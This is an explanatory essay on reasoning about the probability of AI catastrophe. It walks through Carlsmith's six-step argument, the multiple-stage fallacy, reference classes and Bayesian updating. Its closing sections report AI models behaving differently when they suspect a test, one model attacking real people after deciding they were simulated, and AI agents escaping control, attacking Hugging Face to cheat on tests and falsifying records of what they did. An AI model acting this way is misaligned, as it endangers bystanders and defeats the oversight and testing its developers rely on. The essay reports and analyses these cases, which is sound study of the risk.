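Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 3. Few people now deny that AI will surpass humans at a great deal of valuable work, though they disagree about whether that includes judgement and persuasion. Premise 4 looks plausible if a capable system has a lasting goal that conflicts with ours. Much of the resistance to it, including Pinker's, is really doubt that training would produce such a system, which is an objection to premise 3.

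The dispute about speed also affects more than one premise. If AI improves over decades, people can test each generation, fix its faults and use it to guard against the next, which makes both human defeat and political failure much less likely. If AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them in a year or two, the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may not have time to act. Someone who expects slow progress and patchy, correctable faults can therefore accept nearly everything Carlsmith says about power and still consider catastrophe very unlikely.

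## How much weight a long chain of reasoning deserves

Two people can agree that all six premises of an argument are likely and still give very different odds that all six are true. If one of them gives each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, she gets about a 5% chance that all six hold. If the other gives each premise 90%, he gets about 53%. They could discuss every premise without noticing that they disagree, because both would call 60% and 90% "likely".

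### Carlsmith's arithmetic

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six steps, so anyone can see how he reached 5%. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all of them cover the years before 2070.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
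| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

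The third and fifth steps, both at 40%, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought that training hard against every visible attempt to gain power might help a lot, and that companies would have good reasons not to release a system they couldn't trust. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the defeat of humanity.

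Small changes to the factors make a large difference to the product. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%, a more than sixfold difference. Yet few people could say with confidence whether the chance of strong incentives, for example, is 70%, 80% or 90%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found reasonable, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

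So his later increase to more than 10% didn't require him to change sides. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that someone could now treat the first two steps as nearly certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives an overall estimate of just under 10%.

Soares went through the same argument and came out at 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he used a shorter version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix, with three steps instead of six:

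| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

The last step matters most, because if Soares accepted Carlsmith's 20% for it and kept his other two numbers, his total would fall from 77% to 16%. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to defeat everyone at once, for example with tiny machines that spread silently into every human body, and he thinks the main obstacle to building them is the quality of thinking required. He also expects improvements in thinking to produce jumps in what can be built, just as a hundred thousand hours of work by trained software engineers can produce things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't.

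Carlsmith found that comparison fairly convincing but doubted that technologies in general arrive so suddenly. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also said that AI takeover scenarios are harder to construct without such machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking. The two men therefore agree much more about whether the argument is coherent than about how a conflict between people and AI would go.

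### Why sceptics distrust long chains

Many sceptics object to multiplying the probabilities of many steps before they dispute any particular number. The errors multiply too. If each of Carlsmith's first five factors is a third too high, the product is more than four times too high. The worried and doubtful participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps.

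By itself, though, this is a reason to be uncertain about the answer rather than to lower it, because factors that are too low make the product too low in the same way. Sceptics also need to argue that the errors probably lean towards overestimating the risk, and there is some reason to think they do. People who write out an argument for catastrophe have usually been worried for years, and so have the friends who check it. Carlsmith said that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct. When he moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

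He also doubted his story because it felt like one very specific way for the future to go, and he suspected that such visions usually turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed at the time. For example, he thought that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons, and more use of them, than the world has seen. The people who made such predictions had a plausible chain of reasoning, but it left out some of what held governments back.

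Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a more careful version of Huang's complaint that such numbers have no basis in science. It accepts probabilities where people can compare them with outcomes over time, but denies that a 15% chance of extinction is a statement about the world at all. It contrasts p(doom) with things researchers can measure, such as how often present alignment methods fail.

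This is a reason not to quote p(doom) to two decimal places, but it's also a reason to break the question into steps. Nobody can observe a 5% chance of extinction, but people can observe whether companies build AI systems that plan, whether those systems seek power, and how much damage they do. If power-seeking AI did a trillion dollars of damage next year, we would know that Carlsmith's fourth step had happened.

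### The multiple-stage fallacy

Risk advocates, for their part, complain that long chains make disaster look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) is a political forecast. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at a little under 2%.

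By March 2016 Trump had got through four of Silver's six stages. Silver's figures gave him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, and so a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky didn't think a low estimate in 2015 was crazy, but he argued that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than anyone had thought, and so is more likely to survive the fifth.

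Suppose half the students in a school pass every exam they take and the other half fail every one. A student chosen at random has a 50% chance of passing any given exam. If you multiply the chances for six exams, you get less than 2%, but the true chance that the student passes all six is 50%, because anyone who passes the first is certain to pass the other five.

Yudkowsky describes two more mistakes. People forget that there may be several routes to the same result, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. For example, twenty stages at a cautious-sounding 90% each multiply to about 12%.

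Carlsmith knew about all three problems. His probabilities are conditional, though he admitted that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which the earlier steps had come true. He also said that his overall estimate was a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise holding, and that he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. To see whether the number of steps was affecting the answer, he redid the calculation with three steps and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this check was weak, because by then he was used to the first set of numbers. Soares thought that even his own 77% was probably too low because he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy.

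Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen at death would one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he could think of only one that was at all likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He added that businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it does much better than a single guess.

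Kaufman is right that the chance of several things all happening is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. But his business example is less helpful for AI, because a company can count how many people dropped out at each stage last month, and Carlsmith had no such counts. Breaking a question into steps shows people where they disagree, as it did with Soares, but it can't supply the evidence for any of the steps.

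Risk advocates can also use the calculation at the start of this section to argue the opposite. Soares argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, the companies that build the most powerful AI have to recognise a real solution and use it, and governments must not get in the way. If survival takes six such things and each has a 60% chance, humanity has about a 5% chance of surviving.

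Dividing any outcome into required steps tends to make it look unlikely, so the length of the list proves nothing. The argument depends on whether the steps are really required. Carlsmith lists six steps that must all happen for this kind of catastrophe to occur, whereas Soares lists things the defenders must get right, and one failure may be enough to kill everybody. Soares accepts that his steps are connected, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage others. But he doesn't think ours is that competent, and cites its response to COVID as evidence. His confidence therefore depends much more on a low opinion of human institutions than on the number of things they have to get right.

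### Which precedents count

Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning altogether can start from history instead. People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has caused human extinction, so the base rate is zero. This suggests that the chance is low for the next technology, but doesn't prove it is zero.

How low depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that someone compares AI with. Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, devised a simple rule for estimating a chance from a short record:

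estimated chance = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

If AI is the next major technology after a hundred others, none of which caused extinction, the rule gives 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. Suppose instead AI is more like the arrival of a more intelligent species. The usual example is humans, after whose arrival chimpanzees lost control of their own future. With one case and one loss of control, the rule gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

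Neither figure is reliable, because a hundred is an arbitrary count and one case is too few to establish a track record. But the example shows that the choice of reference class can determine the answer before anyone has looked at AI itself.

AI fits badly into both classes, technology and new species. Earlier technologies caused harm without any intent. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would be working against the people trying to stop it. The species comparison is weak because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people design AI systems, train them and decide where to use them. A sceptic who classes AI as a technology is assuming that it will stay a tool, while a risk advocate who classes it as a new species is assuming that it will have goals of its own and act on them. The two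 sides already disagree about those assumptions, so choosing a class doesn't resolve the argument.

It's more honest to give each class some weight. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, and gives the other 10% to the comparison with a new species, would get between 7% and 8% from the two figures above, nearly all of it from the 10%. A zero base rate therefore supports a very small probability only for someone who is very sure that past technologies are the right comparison.

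The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, bears on who has to prove their case. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recalls that somebody asked before the test whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. No explosion had ever done so, but the physicists at Los Alamos didn't rely on that record. They worked out whether the reaction could sustain itself, found a satisfactory margin of safety, and went ahead. They could be confident because scientists understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

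No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, so risk advocates can't show that it would kill everyone, and developers can't show that it wouldn't. Neither side should be believed by default, but the decision whether to go ahead also depends on who bears the danger. People usually expect someone who wants to expose the public to a new drug to show that it's safe, and someone who wants to ban a product to show that it's harmful. Advanced AI is a product that could expose everyone to danger, so each side can cite a reasonable rule, and how much proof to demand becomes a question about policy as well as evidence.

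### Arguments nobody in the room can refute

Some people hear the argument for catastrophe, can't find a mistake in it, and still don't believe it. Alexander, now one of the best-known risk advocates, defended this attitude in a 2013 essay called *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right too. The replies to the rebuttals also convinced him, and this went on for several more rounds.

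He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. They were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. Even if a new theory of the Bronze Age makes complete sense to him, he won't change his mind.

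Bayes' rule supports him. If false arguments in some field convince you as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is 1, and your odds shouldn't change. If you know the field well enough that 90% of the true arguments convince you but only 30% of the false ones do, the ratio is 3, and a convincing argument should triple your odds. So the policy makes sense for people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject, and it makes less sense as they learn more.

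Refusing to follow strange arguments protects people best when skilled persuaders target them and they have a better source to rely on. Alexander mentions dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking lovers, and he praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them. But the policy also keeps people believing whatever they already believe. Alexander notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. If everyone refused to follow strange arguments, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong, and he is glad that some people never learn to refuse them.

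Falling back on expert opinion helps less with AI than with the Bronze Age, because AI experts have no settled view. Someone who decides to trust the pioneers of deep learning must still choose between Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the risk of catastrophe. If she instead trusts whatever sounds normal, she will mostly adopt her friends' opinions.

The policy also applies only to arguments. A person who won't be talked into believing that AI systems might deceive their makers can still look at tests of whether they do. She becomes unteachable when she treats test results as one more clever argument, or when she uses the policy only on conclusions she dislikes. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would change her mind, other than a cleverer argument.

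Cegłowski's talk is about much the same temptation. Its subtitle is "The Idea That Eats Smart People", and it starts by making the idea look hard to resist. He draws six premises from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics stops intelligence at the human level.
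4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, not of brains.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

He presents these as modest assumptions that together lead to disaster. A listener who accepts them one at a time may feel trapped by the end and decide that something must be wrong.

An ordinary check of the premises reveals a gap in this argument. Five of them are about what minds and machines could do. Only the sixth mentions goals, and it doesn't imply that the goals would conflict with ours. A self-improving machine whose goals matched ours would satisfy all six, so the argument is missing a premise about misalignment. For anyone with the time and knowledge to do it, looking for the missing step is better than distrusting the whole chain, because it leaves a definite question to investigate.

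### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In 2025 Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, tried to use a long chain of reasoning while still distrusting such chains. He started with a list of eleven reasons why AI might not doom humanity, compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme of debates about AI risk. Robins gave each reason a probability, such as a 1% chance that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, and calculated a 37.5% chance that none of them would hold.

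The 37.5% estimate seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three correction factors. He used 0.75 because predictions of doom have always failed, 0.2 because superforecasters see little danger, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments weren't behaving as if they saw any. Together these come to 0.09, which lowers the estimate to 3.38%.

The result was quite fragile. During his debate with Shapira, published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), Robins raised his estimate from about 3% to 8%, largely by revising the correction factors. Shapira warned him that the eleven reasons weren't independent and guessed that a proper model would need something like 11,000.

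Robins made two mistakes in the discounting. One was to multiply the probability by his corrections, which he called Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, so it should multiply the odds. A 37.5% chance is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, which is a probability of 5.1%, about 1.5 times the figure he published.

He had also counted some evidence more than once. Superforecasters knew that earlier prophecies of doom had failed and that governments were calm, so their low forecasts already reflected both. If he had kept only the factor for superforecasters and applied it to the odds, he would have reached about 11%.

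In 2026 Robins decided that his method had been completely wrong and raised his estimate to 17.42%. New evidence had increased the chain's figure only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Under the old method, that would have moved his estimate from 3.38% to 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from changing how he discounted the chain's figure.

He dropped the factor for failed prophecies because most earlier prophets of doom were cranks or zealots, while many of the people warning about AI are leaders in the field. He added that if an earlier prophecy of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. That is a fair point about extinction, but many failed prophecies were about famine or tyranny, which would have left survivors to record them. He should still have applied some discount for failed prophecies, though perhaps a smaller one.

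Robins also dropped the factor for insiders because he decided that incentives and political caution could explain their silence. By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help slow progress at the frontier. That statement should have counted as evidence of danger if the insiders' earlier silence was evidence of safety, but he gave it no weight in either direction.

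The largest change was in how he used the superforecasters. In a survey that year, their median estimate was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the same as doom, since AI could take control without killing anyone. He gave their figure a weight of 60% and his own a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

In an average like this, it hardly matters how low the superforecasters' number is. If they had said one in a billion, Robins would still have ended up at 16.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. The ordinary average is right if he thinks there is a 40% chance that his own model is correct and a 60% chance that theirs is. The logarithmic average makes more sense if he regards both figures as rough estimates of the same probability and wants a very low figure to pull the result down further than a fairly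 low one.

Robins said that he trusted the superforecasters' ability to predict the future more than his own, and that his 60% was largely arbitrary. He also acknowledged that he could have used logarithms to take the average. Given how much he trusts the superforecasters, it is hard to justify a method whose result would barely change if they became a million times more confident. He was right in 2025 to discount a figure built from eleven guesses, though he did it badly, and right in 2026 to stop counting the same evidence twice. But most of the jump to 17.42% came from his choice of average. If he had used logarithms, he would have ended up close to the 5.1% that his original factors should have given him.

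## What would count as evidence for or against the risk

Robins's estimate rose fivefold with hardly any new evidence. Some sceptics think the whole case for catastrophe has equally little evidence behind it, and that no observation could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, calling the pair's method closer to theology than to science.

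### Can anyone test these claims?

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training goes wrong should predict something about the systems we already have. Millions of people use those systems every day, often in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its aims, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply by describing a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He would hand them out whether he was generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence for it.

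But we trust the man with the cookies because long experience has taught us that people almost never poison their colleagues, not because the cookies show what kind of man he is. Nobody has such experience of AI systems more capable than humans. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues, grants that the arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and supported by little evidence, but denies that this makes them wrong. Its author is optimistic that developers will solve alignment by gradual improvement, and thinks that much depends on people's priors and on whether they give more weight to theory or to observation.

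How strongly a year without a catastrophe supports the sceptics depends on how likely the risk advocates thought a catastrophe was in that year. Alexander works through a similar case, about sending missiles to Ukraine, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Suppose one theory gives each new type of weapon a 2% chance of making Vladimir Putin launch a nuclear strike, and a rival theory gives it no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees three new weapons arrive without a strike, should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being true.

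Most risk advocates expect the danger to come once AI far exceeds human ability, so they would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2023 or 2024 well below 2%. A year without a catastrophe hardly changes anybody's odds when both sides expected it. Even reaching 2100 without one would be weak evidence for the sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, sceptical participants gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and worried participants gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptical forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

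Years without a catastrophe matter more to someone who has predicted when one would come. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks that, if one ever happens, there is an even chance it happens by the end of 2030. If none has happened by then, she should halve her odds, which lowers her estimate to about 11%. If she instead moves the date back and keeps her 20%, Barnett and colleagues have a fair complaint. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about people on his own side. He recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", and says this is not how evidence works.

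Sceptical claims are also hard to test when they take the form of a tiny probability. Only a catastrophe could refute an estimate of 0.12%, and it might leave no survivors to notice. Claims about how events will unfold are easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. No observation can refute the prescription, but the prediction can be tested. It implies that the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, as the publisher Tim O'Reilly puts it in his account of their ideas. If most hospitals and banks handed their important decisions to AI within a year or two of a model being able to make them, the prediction would have failed. A model proving a famous theorem would be much weaker evidence against it, because the proof is an invention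 and the prediction is about what happens after invention.

Barnett and colleagues claim that developers will make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. As evidence, they cite language models becoming more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. A serious fault that grew worse over several generations of models, while developers were trying hard to remove it, would be strong evidence against this claim.

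### Why the same evidence can widen the gap

Suppose a worried woman and a doubtful man see evidence that they both agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. She starts at 20%, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a credence of about 71%. He starts at 0.12%, so his odds rise from about 1:832 to 10:832, a credence of about 1.2%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, though neither has made a mistake.

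More evidence of the same strength, provided each piece is independent of the others, would change their credences like this:

| Pieces of evidence | Worried | Doubtful | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| One | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| Two | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| Three | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |

Her odds are about 208 times his in every row. Percentages hide this because they can't exceed 100%, and she nears that limit while his estimate is still rising. Evidence of safety makes their percentages look close. A single piece with a ratio of 10 in that direction would take her down to 2.4% and him to 0.012%. So if the camps drift apart after an alarming event, that doesn't show that either side is ignoring the evidence.

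They would converge faster if the same event surprised him more than it surprised her. This can easily happen, because a likelihood ratio depends on what each expects to see if no catastrophe is coming. Perhaps he thinks AI will almost certainly stay a tool with no aims of its own, while she thinks it will probably acquire such aims but that people will probably manage it anyway. Then a system appears that clearly pursues aims nobody gave it. Both would have given this a 90% chance if a catastrophe were coming. If one weren't, she would have given it 45% and he 0.9%. Her likelihood ratio is 2 and his is 100, so her probability of catastrophe rises to 33% and his to 11%, which leaves her odds only about four times his.

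The most useful observations are those that one camp had thought nearly impossible, and people need to say beforehand which those are. Otherwise, a sceptic who learns that an AI system has misbehaved can decide that he had expected it all along, or even that it is good news because somebody caught the system in time. Treating it as good news would make his likelihood ratio less than 1, so he would lower his estimate of the risk while a risk advocate raised theirs.

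### Expecting to become more worried

The same arithmetic also limits what people can expect of their own future opinions. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky called the rule conservation of expected evidence:

today's credence = (chance the evidence appears × credence if it appears) + (chance it doesn't × credence if it doesn't)

Suppose the alarming evidence in the worried woman's case has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 10. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, she should put the chance of seeing the evidence at 14%. Her estimate of the risk should rise to 71% if the evidence appears and fall to just under 12% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average exactly 20%. If she plans to move to 71% when the evidence appears but stay at 20% when it doesn't, her current estimate is too low.

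In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith applies the rule to a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a better model comes out, many people who hadn't been worried become much more worried, even though anyone could have predicted that the models would improve. He asks readers to imagine someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. But GPT-6 feels remote, so she says 10% when asked today. If she expects to be frightened when GPT-6 arrives, and trusts the judgement she will have then, she should be more frightened now.

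Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his 2021 report. He gave powerful, planning AI a 65% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance, which implied that if such machines did arrive, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to feel much less sure than that.

The rule allows people to predict whether their confidence will rise or fall. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. But it would rise by only one percentage point, and the 1% chance that it falls to zero balances this exactly.

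Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that their credence will ever increase tenfold, or more than an even chance that it will ever double. A forecaster at 0.12% should therefore put the chance that he ever reaches 20% at no more than 0.6%, since a greater chance would by itself raise the average of his possible future credences above 0.12%. If he thinks there is a 5% chance of a demonstration that would persuade him of the worried view, his current estimate is already wrong. The same limit applies at the other extreme, so Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

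If sceptics are right, they should mostly expect to become less worried over time. Carlsmith lists some things they might expect to see: another long slump in AI research, better methods for reading what happens inside models, no signs of deception or of reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the intended task), slow and well-coordinated progress, and peer review that exposes confusions in the argument for risk. Since he wrote this, AI research has not slumped, and signs of deception and reward hacking have appeared. A sceptic who was counting on a slump, or on the absence of those signs, now has reason to be more worried. Barnett and colleagues have less reason to change their view, because by 2025 they were already naming reward hacking among the most plausible risks.

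Some sceptics, however, should expect to become more worried over time. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If the river is safe, you will pass a sign after a mile. You will probably see no sign, raise your estimate to 10%, and then go over a small waterfall and live. Similarly, someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be deadly can expect to become only somewhat more worried as it approaches. If her estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when she sees no sign, either something else changed her mind or she never really believed the 8%.

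Consistency isn't a virtue in itself. Carlsmith more than doubled his own estimate soon after publishing it, a change that by his own rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. He says it is better to say "oops" than to keep the new estimate close to the old one. He also accepts that fear can mislead people when the danger feels close. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise it now. Whether AI is like that is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith trusts his future self more because he will have seen more by then, and he says he must trust that self just as much if it turns out to be less afraid.

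### Good behaviour when a model suspects a test

Testing the models is the most obvious way to gather evidence, but a behavioural test is most informative when the subject doesn't know it is being tested. The latest models often consider whether they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

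Suppose a safe model passes a certain safety test 99.9% of the time, and a dangerous model that hasn't detected that it is being tested passes only 20% of the time. A pass is then about five times as likely from a safe model. If you thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, a pass should lower your estimate to about 5%.

If a dangerous model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and behaves just like a safe one whenever it does, it will pass about 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.03, so a pass lowers your estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 19.5%. If the suspicion comes and goes at random, you would need about fifty such passes to learn as much as you would from one pass by an unsuspecting model. But if the model is recognising something about the design of the test, more runs of the same test may teach you nothing.

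A failure is still strong evidence of danger. In the same example, a dangerous model fails about 3.3% of the time and a safe one 0.1%, so a single failure multiplies the odds of danger by 33 and raises the probability from 20% to 89%.

The 96% probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, which give a narrower measure. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. If 43% were the right number for the example above, the ratio would be 1.8, and a pass would take you from 20% to 12%. That is still useful evidence, but cheema objects that Anthropic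 says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and without that nobody can say how strong the evidence from a pass is.

Believing that it is in a simulation can make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though a sceptic might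 be tempted to dismiss such behaviour as play-acting. Their recommendation seems right, since a model that attacks real people after reasoning that they are simulated is dangerous whether or not it believes that reasoning.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests. Only better training would confirm Barnett and colleagues' prediction that developers will fix faults from one version to the next.

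### The Hugging Face incident

Evidence from outside a planned test doesn't have this weakness, and a great deal of it appeared in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as part of an effort to cheat on their tests. Within weeks, at least four accounts of what the attack meant had appeared.

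The most alarmed response came from Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. For example, she had imagined a few agents acting separately. The joint inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. She also hadn't expected agents to give up their own chances of success to help the group, or to work so hard to falsify records of their actions. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

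By Carlsmith's standard, Cotra is justified in changing her mind a lot, because she was surprised. Her "more than halfway" is much harder to assess. She extrapolates from the difference between two kinds of cheating to a takeover, which assumes that the remaining changes would be of the same kind. The agents cheated to get good scores, and nothing in her account suggests that they sought power over people. She also says that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

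OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It also called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine.

Others thought the first reading was closer to the truth. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would rather see it described in the dry manner of an air-crash report than in terms of "agent civilizations", a phrase from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that such language distracts people from the human failures at OpenAI, where the safeguards were inadequate. Both have a point about the company, but poor security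 explains only why the agents succeeded, not why they tried, which is the question that bears on misalignment.

The fourth reading was that the incident was not evidence about the risk at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects social media replies saying that the story was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The marketing claim is hard to reconcile with the involvement of the police and the more than a thousand unedited transcripts that OpenAI gave to outside investigators. The other two claims may be true, but they are little reason to worry less. A company whose systems are under attack has the same problem whether or not the attacker has intentions, and if models do act out stories they have read, there are many more such stories for them to act out.

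An interpretation of evidence carries more weight if someone committed to it in advance. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that people should get very worried if an AI tried to break out of a test environment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR published a report in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, on 44 cases in which agents at four large companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their restrictions, and some tried to hide what they had done. So the worry that agents would behave this way was already on record, but the scale of the incident and the cooperation involved were not.

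Barnett and colleagues had committed themselves too. They had named reward hacking as a real risk, and the incident was reward hacking on a very large scale. They had also argued that AI systems misbehave in recognisably human ways, not in the alien ways that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The incident somewhat supports this, since Cotra describes agents pressing one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". It fits less well with their remark that people rarely catch AIs plotting, even if this plot was only about test scores. They see the next step as OpenAI fixing the fault, so for them the incident is about as likely in a world that ends well as in one that doesn't, and it should hardly change their odds of extinction. It should shift the odds much more for a sceptic who had thought that AI systems would never pursue anything their makers hadn't asked for. Some people did change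 their minds, including a programmer with forty years' experience who decided to start joining protests, as described in *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months*.

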